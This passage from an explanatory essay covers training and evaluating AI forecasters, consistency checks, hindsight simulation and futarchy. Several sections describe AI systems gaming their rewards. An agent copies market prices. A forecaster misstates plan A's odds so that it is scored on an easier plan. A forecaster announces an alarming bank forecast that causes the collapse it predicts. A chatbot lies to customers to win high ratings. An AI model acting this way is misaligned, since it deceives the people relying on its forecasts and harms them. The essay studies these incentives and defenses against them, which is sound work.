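*Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a similar agent that searches for its own evidence. Its 2,113 training questions all concern dates after the release of its underlying language model. The designers also hid market prices during training, because an agent that saw them could earn a good reward by copying them. The most reliable protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents answer new forecasting questions every day and learn from the outcomes as they arrive. Three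 open models trained this way improved over successive days.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026) reported a larger gain using 5,120 questions generated from news articles. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than always saying 50 per cent, to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211. These figures can't be compared with the Polymarket results, because some sets of questions are easier than others. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), four versions of Claude working without tools scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only about 0.03 better than always forecasting the average frequency of a yes.

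Even a record of what happened can be a proxy. In *Future-as-Label*, a language model read later news reports and judged whether each event had occurred. It never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't influence its judgments. But if the judging model tended to count announced plans as completed ones, the forecaster would learn to predict announcements.

An outcome also gives little information about which part of a long investigation went right or wrong. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a judge model that grades a forecaster's reasoning in segments, using a checklist. This gives more frequent feedback but brings back the weaknesses of checklists. The forecaster was at least tested on real outcomes, using markets that opened after training ended.

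### Close to the best humans by late 2026

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and its questions resolve within four months.

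Metaculus also pits teams of bots against professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Humans still took the top four individual places in the 2026 contest.

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, is contested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters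 had worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable.

ForecastBench supplies the market price for some questions, so an AI system could copy that price instead of making its own forecast. Dominus (2026) checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August 2026. At least 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. A government would therefore gain little accuracy by consulting an AI forecaster on questions that already have an active market. AI forecasters would be more useful on questions nobody is betting on, where there is no price to copy.

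### Forecasts nobody can score for ten years

The questions in these experiments mostly resolve within days or months, whereas Christiano and colleagues' transit designs would take ten years to score. A city could collect thousands of ten-year forecasts at once, but by the time it could score them, it would have stopped using the model that made them. It could use the results to train a newer model, but that model's earlier training data might already include those results.

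A developer could train on short-term questions and hope that the skill carries over to long-term ones, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, which tested only humans, and suggests that the ideal experiment would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events. The surrogate index shortens the wait by using early measurements to estimate long-run results, but it needs older data in which those results are already known.

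In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for mistakes that can be found before the outcome is known. If a model gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it can't sensibly give Argentina a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. At least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A city could likewise ask how likely a new line is to carry at least 40,000 passengers a day in 2036, and how likely it is to carry at least 50,000. The second probability must not be higher than the first.

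The tests used two models that were current at the time. A violation counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of a sports record or running total never go backwards | 42.0% | 16.0% |
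| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row, for Bayes' rule, looks worse than it is because the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy. A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to count as strong, compared with 0.2 for the first two checks. Still, GPT-4 made many contradictory forecasts, and the researchers could find them without waiting until 2036.

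Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure to win from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader could sell it a $1 contract on each for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. In the paper's version, prices move as the trader bets, and the guaranteed profit from forecasts a for an event and b for its opposite is

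−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although the sum of each pair is 0.1 away from 1. Near 0 or 1, a small difference in probability is a large difference in odds.

Models with more consistent forecasts also had better Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. For some checks the correlation was above 0.9, though others were weak predictors. This makes consistency a promising proxy for accuracy, so Paleka and colleagues tried optimising it. They built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until a trader can no longer exploit them. It became more consistent on the checks it optimised, but not on other checks, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong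 inconsistencies between the two answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but the model was no more consistent on the rewording or Bayes' rule checks.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy is vulnerable to causal Goodhart. Better models know more about the world, which makes them both more accurate and more consistent, but reconciling two bad forecasts adds no knowledge. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the first two checks perfectly. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for identifying bad forecasters than for training good ones, and they work best if the developer keeps some of them out of training. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, when researchers will be able to test whether the correlation holds over several years.

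### Ratings after a simulated future

The other way to avoid the delay is to show people a simulated result before they rate an answer. *RLHS* (2025) calls this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a television has a feature it lacks. The customer is pleased and would give a high rating straight away. If a simulation first shows the customer buying the television and finding the feature missing, the rating will be low, so training will no longer reward the chatbot for lying.

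*RLHS* reports tests on three kinds of advice and an experiment with people. Training on hindsight ratings made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate ratings, while users remained highly satisfied. The benefit also carried over between tasks. The method needs no new information about the world when the simulator already contains what the customer will discover, such as the television's features.

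A fuel tax is different, because nobody knows what drivers will do in eight years. A simulation of that future would be a forecast, and an adviser trained on ratings of it would learn to recommend whatever turns out well in the simulator, as the simulated tax planner did. *RLHS* acknowledges that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Simulated hindsight could still help with consequences that experts can predict and voters overlook, such as a cheap bridge that needs expensive repairs within ten years.

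### Betting on policies

Forecasts could also help choose policies. Hanson (2013), in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, proposes futarchy, a form of government in which elected representatives define and measure national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it.

Futarchy relies on decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a particular decision is made. Suppose a country measures welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. One group of contracts pays according to the country's welfare in 2036 if it adopts a fuel tax, and another pays on the same basis if it doesn't. Once the government decides, everyone who bet on the other option gets their money back. *Futarchy*, Hanson's introduction to the idea, describes this as a called-off bet. If traders expect welfare of 62 with the tax and 60 without it, the government adopts the tax.

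AI could make forecasting much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Governments could also ask an AI forecaster what would happen under each policy, without setting up a market. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed there expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test.

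Good forecasts would also correct the overestimate in the city's choice among 1,000 transit plans, where the winning plan's forecast was about twice the plan's true value. A forecaster scored by squared error on many such plans would learn to halve its estimates, and the winning plan's forecast would then be right on average. This works only if the new plans resemble the ones the forecaster was trained on.

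### When the decision itself is a clue

A forecast of what will happen if a government adopts a policy doesn't isolate the policy's effect. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, voters elect the Democrats because the economy is already doing badly. The economy may be worse after a Democratic victory even if the Democrats did nothing to harm it.

The error can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a city is equally likely to grow or stagnate. The chance that it builds a tram line is 80 per cent if it is going to grow and 20 per cent if it is going to stagnate. Welfare is 70 in a growing city and 50 in a stagnating one, and the line would lower it by 2 either way. Perfectly accurate forecasts of welfare would be 64 if the city builds the line and 54 if it doesn't, because the decision to build is a sign of growth.

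One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each case. For a growing city, the forecasts would be 68 with the line and 70 without it, which shows that the line does harm. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 cases, which is too many for human forecasters but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI forecasters can distinguish causes from clues in Freeciv, a computer game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

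The problem also shrinks if the government decides as soon as the market closes, using only what the traders know, because they then learn nothing new from the decision. A more thorough solution is for the city to decide by lottery one time in twenty and count only the bets made on those occasions. The lottery's result doesn't depend on whether the city is growing, so the forecasts would measure the line's real effect.

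A lottery would also remove an incentive to lie. Suppose an AI forecaster estimates that plan A has a 60 per cent chance of success and plan B a 10 per cent chance. If it reports this honestly, the city chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If it instead gives A a 5 per cent chance, the city chooses B, and the expected score is only 0.09, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that A would have been better. If forecasts are scored only when the lottery chooses the plan, the forecaster can't influence which plan it will be scored on. A city might choose a bus timetable by lottery, but it is unlikely to decide on a tunnel that way.

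### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Fluri and colleagues discuss forecasts that influence the outcome, which they call performative predictions. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if its depositors stay calm. If a trusted forecaster announces a 99 per cent chance, the depositors withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the 10 per cent forecast and 0.01 for the 99 per cent forecast, so a forecaster that optimised its score would cause the collapse.

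Developers can avoid teaching a forecaster to influence the outcomes it predicts by training it on past events, or on forecasts that nobody reads until the event is over, since the forecast then can't affect the outcome. The incentive returns if they keep training the forecaster on the results of its published forecasts. A government can publish forecasts without using them in training, but this gives up the most relevant data. Even then, if a calm forecast and an alarming one would each prove accurate once published, someone has to make the value judgment that the calm one is better.

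### Choosing what to measure

Futarchy deliberately leaves such judgments to politics. Hanson told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to change how democracies gather information but not how they judge values. Governments already pursue some idea of welfare, and writing it down at least lets voters argue about it. Hanson also argues that people who recommend a policy because statistical studies suggest it will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market. To protect the measurements, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests independent agencies that check each other and courts that can strike down some changes to the definition.

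These replies answer the complaint that futarchy lets gamblers choose a country's goals well, but they are less convincing as an answer to Goodhart's law. A government that follows several vague goals pursues none of them very hard, while futarchy would adopt any policy that raises one number. If that number is flawed, better forecasters would make the problem worse by identifying the policies that exploit the flaw. If the welfare measure ignores noise at night, for example, traders who know that a tram line will keep a district awake have no reason to bet against it. The legislature can start counting night-time noise in the measure the following year, but the city may have built the line by then.
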